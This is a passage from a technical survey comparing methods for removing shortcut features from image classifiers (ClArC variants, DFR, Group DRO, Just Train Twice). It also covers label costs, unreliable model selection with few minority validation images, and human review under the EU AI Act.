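where $\mathbf{z}$ is the average activation of the images without the shortcut. Afterwards all images have the same amount of the shortcut, so later layers can't use it to tell them apart.

The earlier example of two neurons shows how this can go wrong. A ruler adds only to the first neuron, so its direction is (1, 0), while lighting adds equally to both. If the average image without a ruler has activations (3, 3), the projection changes an image with a ruler from (5, 3) to (3, 3), as intended. But it also changes a dim image without a ruler from (1, 1) to (3, 1). Those are the activations of an equally dim image with a ruler, so the correction has in effect added the shortcut to a clean image. The projection leaves another feature intact only if its direction is at right angles to the shortcut's, and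 the lighting direction, (1, 1), is not at right angles to (1, 0).

P-ClArC also applies the same change to every class. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) planted a timestamp in ImageNet as a shortcut for the class "tench", a kind of fish. Projecting out the timestamp lowered accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which similar features are valid evidence.

### RR-ClArC

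Dreyer and colleagues developed RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason ClArC, to avoid this problem. Instead of changing the activations, it trains the later layers to ignore the shortcut's direction. Training minimises

$$\text{loss on the labels} + \lambda\left(\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\big[\mathbf{m}\cdot f(\mathbf{a})\big]\cdot\mathbf{v}\right)^2.$$

Here $f(\mathbf{a})$ contains the network's class scores and $\mathbf{m}$ selects the classes to correct. The expression in brackets measures how fast the selected score changes as the activations move along $\mathbf{v}$. A rate of 3 gives a penalty of $9\lambda$, and if training reduces the rate to 0.5, the penalty falls to $0.25\lambda$. The earlier layers must stay fixed, or the network could represent the shortcut in a new direction that the penalty does not cover.

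This resembles the penalty that Ross and colleagues used on marked pixels, but it also works for shortcuts that have no specific location in the image. To create such shortcuts, Dreyer and colleagues brightened hand X-rays and embedded a barely visible message in the pixel values of skin images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, on clean test images and on images that all contained the shortcut.

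| Method | Hand X-rays, clean | Hand X-rays, brighter | Skin images, clean | Skin images, hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| Pixel penalty | 78.4 | 49.6 | 83.1 | 68.7 |
| P-ClArC | 65.2 | 35.1 | 19.7 | 29.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 75.6 |

P-ClArC severely reduced this network's performance on skin images. With another network, VGG-16, it did almost as well as RR-ClArC on the brighter X-rays (77.4% versus 77.7%), so its success seems to depend heavily on how the network represents the shortcut.

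Both methods need an accurate direction. Dreyer and colleagues added each artefact to clean images and measured how the activations changed. In VGG-16, the pattern direction had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average change, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from linear classifiers stayed below 0.6, and RR-ClArC corrected the network less well with them. A very large $\lambda$ also reduces accuracy, especially if the direction partly overlaps with a useful feature.

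### How many labels each method needs

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and for every validation image too if the engineer uses group accuracy to choose the settings. DFR can work with group labels on the validation images alone. The two ClArC methods need only a representative sample from one class to compute the direction. The table gives estimated annotation times, at ten seconds per image.

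| Method | Images to label | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 17 hours | 510 hours |
| DFR | Validation images | 3.3 hours | 55 hours |
| P-ClArC and RR-ClArC | A sample, here 100 images | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |

The last row is optimistic when the shortcut's exceptions are rare. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, only 8 of the 400 training images in each class are minority images, so a random sample of 100 from one class would contain about two. An annotator may have to look through most of the class to find all eight. Pahde and colleagues' ranking could shorten this search once someone has a few examples.

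Bender and colleagues point out that the groups become even smaller when there are several shortcuts. If two independent shortcuts each fail in 2% of images, both fail in only 0.04%, which is less than one image on average in a training set of 800. DFR then could not build a set that balances all the combinations.

### Results with true labels

Delzer and Bender compared the four methods under these difficult conditions. The table gives average group accuracy (AGA) in percent, with true group labels.

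| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 |
| CelebA Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
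| CelebA Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 |

RR-ClArC was the best of the four methods on seven versions, but it brought no improvement on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where every other method gained at least five points. None of the methods helped much on CelebA Blond. Eight blond men are probably too few to represent all the ways blond men differ from other people.

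DFR looks much weaker here than on the larger benchmarks, where it roughly matched Group DRO. Except on Follicles, it had only 32 images for retraining, most of them already memorised. Delzer and Bender also continued training the existing last layer instead of starting a new one, as the original method does, which may explain some of DFR's poor performance.

Where the correction was applied also mattered. For background brightness in Squares, P-ClArC worked best directly after the first convolutional layer. DFR changes only the last layer, which may be too late for such a simple feature. Group DRO can change all layers, but like DFR, it started from a network that had memorised its minority images. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, although no run took more than two hours on these small datasets.

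### Results with SpRAy labels

Delzer and Bender then repeated the corrections with labels from SpRAy clusters, on the five versions where the clusters were good enough to use. Each cell shows AGA with true labels, followed by AGA with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1, 52.1 | 61.3, 64.2 | 78.6, 76.1 | 79.6, 86.8 |
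| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9, 68.8 | 77.1, 76.8 | 85.2, 76.2 | 92.4, 90.4 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5, 54.0 | 56.3, 59.6 | 65.9, 64.6 | 68.7, 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8, 77.5 | 81.0, 77.0 | 81.5, 76.5 | 75.1, 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7, 76.1 | 79.2, 73.5 | 76.6, 78.3 | 79.8, 68.8 |
| Mean | 63.7 | 69.6, 65.7 | 71.0, 70.2 | 77.6, 74.3 | 79.1, 75.8 |

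Three of the four methods kept most of their benefit on average. RR-ClArC's gain over the uncorrected networks fell from 15.4 to 12.1 points, P-ClArC's from 13.9 to 10.7 and Group DRO's from 7.3 to 6.5. DFR's fell from 5.9 to 2.0. But these averages leave out the four versions without usable clusters, where an engineer relying on SpRAy could not have applied any of the methods.

RR-ClArC had the highest average but also the largest losses. It fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on CelebA Smiling and from 79.8% to 68.8% on Follicles, where the uncorrected network reached 72.5%. An engineer without true labels could not have reliably noticed that the correction had done harm. P-ClArC was safer in that its AGA was higher than the uncorrected network's in every experiment. But on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, P-ClArC with SpRAy labels lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%.

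Label quality can't explain all the differences. In 5 of the 20 comparisons, AGA was higher with SpRAy labels than with true ones. RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points on the symmetric version of Squares, where only about three of the 1,000 labels were wrong. On the asymmetric version, P-ClArC lost 9 points although more than 99% of the labels were right. Such large changes with nearly identical labels suggest noise in the experiment, so smaller differences in the table are weak evidence about the methods.

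Much of this noise comes from choosing among many settings with only two validation images in each minority group. On CelebA Smiling, one RR-ClArC network trained with SpRAy labels had a test AGA close to the best result with true labels, but it was not selected because its validation score was not the highest. The wrong labels therefore still allowed a good correction but prevented its selection.

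### Just Train Twice

If naming the shortcut and finding its groups is this unreliable, an engineer could skip both and look for images that the classifier gets wrong. The best-known method of this kind is *Just Train Twice* (JTT), from 2021:

1. Train a first network for a limited number of passes through the data, so that it learns the easy patterns but does not memorise the exceptions.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies in an error set $E$.
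3. Train a second network in which every image in $E$ counts $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(x,y) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(x,y)$$

In a symmetric training set, a first network that used only the shortcut would misclassify exactly the 16 minority images. With $\lambda = 49$, the 8 minority images in each class would together count as much as the 392 majority images, so the shortcut would not help the second network.

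On four benchmarks, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in WGA between standard training and Group DRO, without group labels on the training data. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

Real error sets are much less pure than the one in the example. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, which follow the usual correlation and were probably included because waterbirds are the rarer class. They also helped, since removing them lowered WGA from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered WGA only to 86.0%. JTT thus seems to work more by changing the balance of groups and classes than by selecting particular images.

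### Later methods and how close they come

EIIL, which performed badly when its assumption about shortcuts was wrong, also has two stages. It infers groups from a standard network's errors, then trains a second network to be invariant to those groups. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) finds likely minority images much as JTT does, then trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly whether or not they follow the shortcut. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) learns from the labelled validation images to predict group labels, then predicts them for the training images. The table, from the paper that introduced DFR, compares WGA in percent.

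| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| CnC | Validation, for tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 | Not reported | 68.9 |
| SSA | Validation, for training and tuning | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| DFR | Validation, for training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
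| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

CnC came within three points of Group DRO on Waterbirds and matched it on CelebA. But every method that improved on standard training used group labels on the validation set, at least to choose its settings. Without these labels, methods that infer groups lose most of their advantage. *Just Train Twice* compared JTT with Learning from Failure (LfF) and CVaR DRO, which at every step concentrates on the images with the highest loss. The table gives WGA in percent for settings chosen by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, and for settings chosen by WGA.

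| Method | Waterbirds, by average | Waterbirds, by WGA | CelebA, by average | CelebA, by WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

For JTT, a good choice depends partly on when the first network stops training. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked well. A network that trains too long leaves no errors to collect, a risk that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also notes. The uncorrected networks for seven of Delzer and Bender's nine versions had reached this point.

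A person therefore still has to know the shortcut and label some images, though perhaps not many. JTT reached a WGA of 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, which would take about 20 minutes to label. With half as many, WGA fell to 76.0%. However, about 60 of those 119 images break the correlation, compared with four of 200 in Delzer and Bender's symmetric validation sets.

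Some newer methods need no group labels, even for tuning. In the 2025 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the best WGA among these methods on Waterbirds was within a point of Group DRO's in the table above, again with the help of the balanced validation set. On CelebA, the best was 5.5 points below Group DRO's. These gaps are approximate because the experiments differed in other ways.

### The price of not naming the shortcut

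Inferring groups saves the expert from judging suspected features, but it also prevents them from rejecting a wrong one. With P-ClArC or RR-ClArC, an engineer can check what a direction represents by looking at heatmaps or the images that score highest on it. JTT produces only a list of misclassified images. A person could inspect the roughly 250 images in the Waterbirds error set in about 40 minutes, but since about half of them show waterbirds on water, they might conclude that the network is simply bad at recognizing waterbirds.

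An error set can also consist mainly of majority-group images. Delzer and Bender's network for the symmetric version of CelebA Smiling had not memorised its 800 training images and misclassified 82 of them. Only 16 of the 800 belong to the minority groups, so at least 66 of the errors were on majority images. Some of these faces may have had a watermark of medium opacity, which would make the shortcut hard to read. JTT would have given the misclassified majority images the same extra weight as any misclassified minority images.

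Wrong class labels are more harmful, because the second network learns from each of them many times. In the earlier example of a symmetric training set with 2% wrong labels, about half of the error set would be mislabelled. With $\lambda = 20$, the share of wrong labels in the weighted training data rises from 2% to 23%. The task feature still predicts the recorded labels better than the shortcut does, but memorising the wrong labels now also reduces the training loss substantially. AFR's accuracy fell sharply when Jo and colleagues tested it with flipped labels, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

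## Choosing and accepting a corrected model

A correction that makes a classifier worse does little harm if the engineer notices and discards it. To notice, the engineer needs a score that reflects performance on the minority groups, and the usual scores depend on images that people have labelled. The engineer also needs this score to choose between candidates, because most correction methods have many settings. For example, Delzer and Bender could apply P-ClArC, which removes the shortcut's direction from the activations, at 13 places in the network, take examples from either class, compute the direction in two ways and summarise the activations in three. They kept whichever of the 156 combinations had the highest average group accuracy (AGA) on the validation set.

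### The odds with two images per group

In eight of the nine dataset versions, each minority group has two validation images, so its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right half the time on such a group has a one in four chance of getting both images right. If an engineer tries 100 settings that all produce classifiers like this, and the trials are independent, about 25 will score 100% by luck. The symmetric versions have two minority groups, which lowers the chance of scoring 100% on both to 1 in 16, but about six of the 100 settings will still do so by luck.

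Real trials are not independent, because every candidate starts from the same network and is tested on the same two images. Far more than 25 candidates may pass if both images are easy, and even good candidates may fail if one is unusual.

Flukes do most damage when good settings are rare. Suppose only 5 of the 100 settings produce a classifier that is right 90% of the time on the minority group:

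| Accuracy on the group | Settings | Chance of getting both images right | Expected number with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 81% | 4 |
| 50% | 95 | 25% | 24 |

An engineer who picked one of the 28 at random would get a good classifier about one time in seven.

More images would solve the problem. If a classifier had to get 18 of 20 images right in each group, one that is right half the time would pass a group about once in 5,000 trials, and one that is right 90% of the time would pass in about two trials out of three. But each minority group makes up 1% of the data, so a validation set would need about 2,000 images to include 20 from that group. Marking the shortcut in all 2,000 at ten seconds each would take about five and a half hours.

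### Validation scores and test scores

The uncorrected network for the symmetric version of Camelyon17 shows how misleading two images can be. Its only two validation errors were in the same minority group, so its validation accuracy on the other minority group was 100%. On the test set, its accuracy on the worst group was 9.2%. Assuming it made no mistakes on the majority groups, its test accuracy on the other minority group was only about 12%.

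Choosing among corrected networks was also unreliable. For the best P-ClArC candidate at each layer, Delzer and Bender found validation scores well above the test scores. On Squares, both scores peaked at the same layer, so they chose the right one. On the asymmetric version of CelebA Blond, the validation score peaked at layer 1 and the test score at layer 6, so they chose the wrong layer.

The follicle validation set has more than two images in each minority group, but chance still affected which network was selected. The P-ClArC network with the best validation score reached a test AGA of 76.6%. Another network, which differed only in how the direction was computed, reached 81.1% but was not selected.

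Delzer and Bender examined the 20 candidates with the highest validation scores for RR-ClArC, which trains the network to ignore the shortcut's direction. With true group labels on the follicles, candidates with similar validation scores had quite different test scores, and some did worse than the uncorrected network. The candidate with the highest validation score still did best on the test set. With labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their attribution maps, validation scores didn't help predict test scores, and picking a candidate at random would have worked about as well.

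Replacing group accuracy with the average loss in each group made no substantial difference in their preliminary comparisons. The loss also reflects the classifier's confidence, but it is calculated from the same few images.

A smaller search helps more. For Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss, they tried only five values of one setting, which they think helped make its results more consistent. By the odds above, five trials would produce about one fluke instead of 25. An engineer with very few minority images may therefore do better with a method that has few settings, even if another method has a higher best score.

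### Why overall accuracy favours the shortcut

Overall accuracy can be computed from all validation images without group labels, but on biased data a shortcut classifier can score higher than a corrected one.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) observed a related problem in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*. For part of training on Waterbirds, accuracy on minority images rose while accuracy on majority images fell. Average accuracy dropped for a while, so an engineer who stopped training at peak average accuracy would have stopped too early.

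They measure the cost of selecting by average accuracy as a ratio, the Price of Unawareness:

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\text{best test WGA among all candidates}}{\text{test WGA of the candidate with the highest validation accuracy}}$$

WGA is worst-group accuracy, and a ratio of 1 means that the missing group labels do not reduce it. The published results of *Just Train Twice* imply a ratio of roughly 1.4 on Waterbirds and 2.0 on CelebA. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues selected models by validation accuracy on Waterbirds, three correction methods, including Just Train Twice, did no better on the worst group than comparable uncorrected networks.

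Their own method, TAB, avoids the choice because it has no settings of its own. It records the loss of every training image throughout a first training run and splits each class into two clusters by these histories. It then repeats images from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new network. TAB doesn't check whether the smaller cluster is really a minority group, and mislabelled images could have unusual loss histories too.

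Small-sample experiments seem to support the opposite advice. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compared tuning for the worst group with tuning by overall loss on artificial data. Tuning for the worst group improved that group's results with 26,000 training points, but with 260, the worst-group score was so noisy that tuning by overall loss was often more reliable. Both findings can be true, because the worst-group score is noisy and the overall score is biased. When a shortcut matches the label in 98% of images, a less noisy score is no improvement if it favors models that use the shortcut.

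### Worst-class accuracy

A compromise is to compute accuracy separately for each class and select the model whose lower value is highest, which needs only the class labels. *Change is Hard* (2023) compared such criteria in a study of 20 training methods and more than 10,000 networks. The table shows how many percentage points of test WGA are lost under each criterion, compared with stopping each training run at its best possible moment. The average covers six datasets.

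| Selection criterion | Average loss | Loss on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Smallest difference between classes | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Worst-class F1 score | 5.1 | 13.4 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 |

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy thus recovered most of what selecting by overall accuracy lost. But four of the six datasets have one class much rarer than the other, which probably explains much of the advantage. In CelebA, the worst group is blond men and the rare class is blond people, so a classifier that does poorly on the class also tends to do poorly on the group. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures without this imbalance, selecting by overall accuracy lost 1.9 points and selecting by worst-class accuracy lost 1.5.

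Delzer and Bender's two designs show when the criterion can work. Compare a classifier that uses only the shortcut with one that uses only the task feature and is right 90% of the time in every group:

| Dataset design | Worst-class accuracy, shortcut only | Worst-class accuracy, task feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (490, 10, 10, 490) | 98% | 90% |
| Asymmetric (250, 250, 490, 10) | 50% | 90% |

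The criterion picks the right classifier in the asymmetric design, where the shortcut fails for half of one class, but the wrong one in the symmetric design, where the shortcut works equally well for both classes. An engineer who does not know what the shortcut is cannot tell which case applies.

Estimating accuracy on new, unlabelled images cannot yet replace measuring it with labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current estimation algorithms fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations. They worked much better within a single class, where the correlation with the label disappears, but sorting images by class requires labels.

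### Selecting by inferred groups

Software can also guess the groups in the validation set. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses a deliberately biased classifier for this. It sorts the validation images by their true class $y$ and by the biased classifier's prediction $y_{\text{bias}}$, then averages the candidate's accuracy over all the resulting cells:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,y_{\text{bias}}} \mathrm{Acc}(y, y_{\text{bias}})$$

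Here $K$ is the number of classes. If the biased classifier uses only the shortcut, the four cells of a two-class problem are the four groups, and the score equals AGA. With few classes, the paper recommends using the lowest cell value instead of the average.

This replaces the group labels but does not supply the missing images, so the minority cells of a small validation set still contain about two images each. A minority cell can even be empty. If the uncorrected Camelyon17 network had been the biased classifier, both of its errors would have been in one minority cell and none in the other. Any mislabelled images would also be in the minority cells.

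Inferred groups seem more useful on larger datasets. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), several correction methods did worse than standard training on CelebA when models were selected by average validation accuracy. The paper's own method, with models selected using the groups it had inferred, did much better. It also beat the other methods when average accuracy was used, so the selection criterion explains only part of its lead. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also tunes its settings on WGA estimated from inferred groups.

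When there are many groups, the lowest group accuracy is especially noisy. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that averaging the accuracies of the three worst groups generally led to better model choices on such datasets. With four groups, this average is close to the average group accuracy (AGA), and using it made no significant difference.

Some of the newest methods still use labels at this step. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network without group labels, but uses a group-labelled validation set to refit the last layer of each saved version and choose among them. It ranks the versions after refitting because a network with a poor last layer may still contain good features. Among methods with the same access to labels, it raised average WGA on the benchmarks from 83.9% to 87.0%.

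### Feedback accuracy

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), in which a teacher judges altered images, has a selection score of its own. Bender and colleagues call it feedback accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{feedback}} = \frac{N_{\text{accepted}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of counterfactuals made from the validation images, and $N_{\text{accepted}}$ is the number in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. The teacher rejects most counterfactuals for a classifier that relies on a watermark, because they change only the watermark, and accepts most of those for a classifier that relies on the mouth, because they change the smile.

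The score has the advantage of using majority images too. A classifier that relies on the shortcut gets these images right, so its ordinary accuracy on them doesn't reveal the shortcut, but altering the images does. With four counterfactuals for each of 200 validation images, the score is based on 800 judgments instead of a handful of minority images.

However, each candidate needs new counterfactuals. At ten seconds per verdict, 800 verdicts for one candidate take 2.2 hours, and comparing 20 candidates would take 44 hours. Delzer and Bender used feedback accuracy to decide how long to retrain, for up to 20 passes through the data, but their teacher was an oracle model, so the feedback took no human time.

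The score also depends on how well the teacher judges images, because it measures agreement with the teacher rather than accuracy. A teacher who accepts everything gives every classifier 100%. A vision-language model that shares the classifier's shortcut would accept images in which only the shortcut has changed. The same teacher also judged the images used for retraining, so a classifier that has learned the teacher's mistakes gets a higher score for them.

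The result also depends on the image generator. If the generator cannot make a face smile without also making the watermark bolder, the images generated for a classifier that uses only the watermark will show convincing smiles, and the classifier will pass. Even with an oracle teacher, selecting by feedback accuracy on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17 chose a network with a lower WGA than the uncorrected one.

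### Looking for a second shortcut

A high AGA for one known shortcut gives no information about others. For example, the Camelyon17 images with a black bar all showed healthy tissue from one hospital. Giving the hospitals equal weight within each class would remove the advantage of the colour cast, but the bar would still appear only on healthy tissue. A classifier that could no longer use colour might rely more on the bar.

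The engineer therefore has to repeat the search on the corrected classifier. Counterfactuals help here because the generator blocks changes it has already used, so an image's second, third and fourth counterfactuals can reveal features with a weaker influence on the classifier.

No search can prove that no shortcuts remain, so the engineer needs a stopping rule. CFKD runs for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy. Delzer and Bender ran only one round because further rounds bring diminishing returns. Extra rounds also produce more candidate classifiers, so if all are compared on the same validation images, one is more likely to score well by chance. A sensible rule would be to set a maximum number of rounds in advance and stop earlier if a new search finds no suspected shortcut whose removal affects the classifier more than a placebo edit does.

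### Evidence for a reviewer

The validation score used to select a classifier is poor evidence for accepting it. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) explains why for a related task, correcting estimates of how well a treatment works in different groups. The remaining bias looks smaller than it is when measured on the data used to tune the correction, whereas independent data give an unbiased estimate. For a classifier, this means setting aside labelled images that are not used for training or selection.

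The number of images determines how much a reviewer can conclude. If a classifier gets $n$ out of $n$ random images from a group right, the reviewer can claim with 95% confidence that its accuracy on the group is at least $0.05^{1/n}$:

| Images from the group, all classified correctly | Accuracy the reviewer can claim |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If the group makes up 1% of the data, an annotator has to look through about 2,900 images to find 29, which takes eight hours at ten seconds each. This search may take more human time than any other step in the debugging loop, and an automatic judge of suspected features does not shorten it. Software could rank the images to find the group's images sooner, but the highest-ranked ones may not be typical of the group.

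The report to the reviewer should include precision as well as group accuracy. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. *Change is Hard* found that networks with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, so a corrected classifier that finds more cancers in a neglected group may also raise more false alarms.

Counterfactual images from before and after the correction can show a reviewer how the classifier's reasoning has changed. In one comparison by Bender and colleagues, the counterfactual that made the classifier label a dark-haired person blond added make-up before CFKD and changed the hair colour after it. A pathologist could assess similar pairs without knowing anything about neural networks. A few selected pairs are weak evidence, so the reviewer should see a random sample.

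### Whether the rules require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act does not say who must choose between corrected classifiers, so software could select one, but the people overseeing it would still need to know which groups it performs poorly on. Article 9 requires developers to test such systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, which also guards against setting a threshold to fit a classifier that scored well by chance.

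As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to uses such as hiring from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 would probably not apply to the follicle classifier, which helps assess chemicals rather than patients. Bender and colleagues designed CFKD for use under Good Laboratory Practice, the international quality rules for such safety studies. They want the software to run with minimal human supervision, but the rules require a named study director to sign the final report and take responsibility for the validity of the data.
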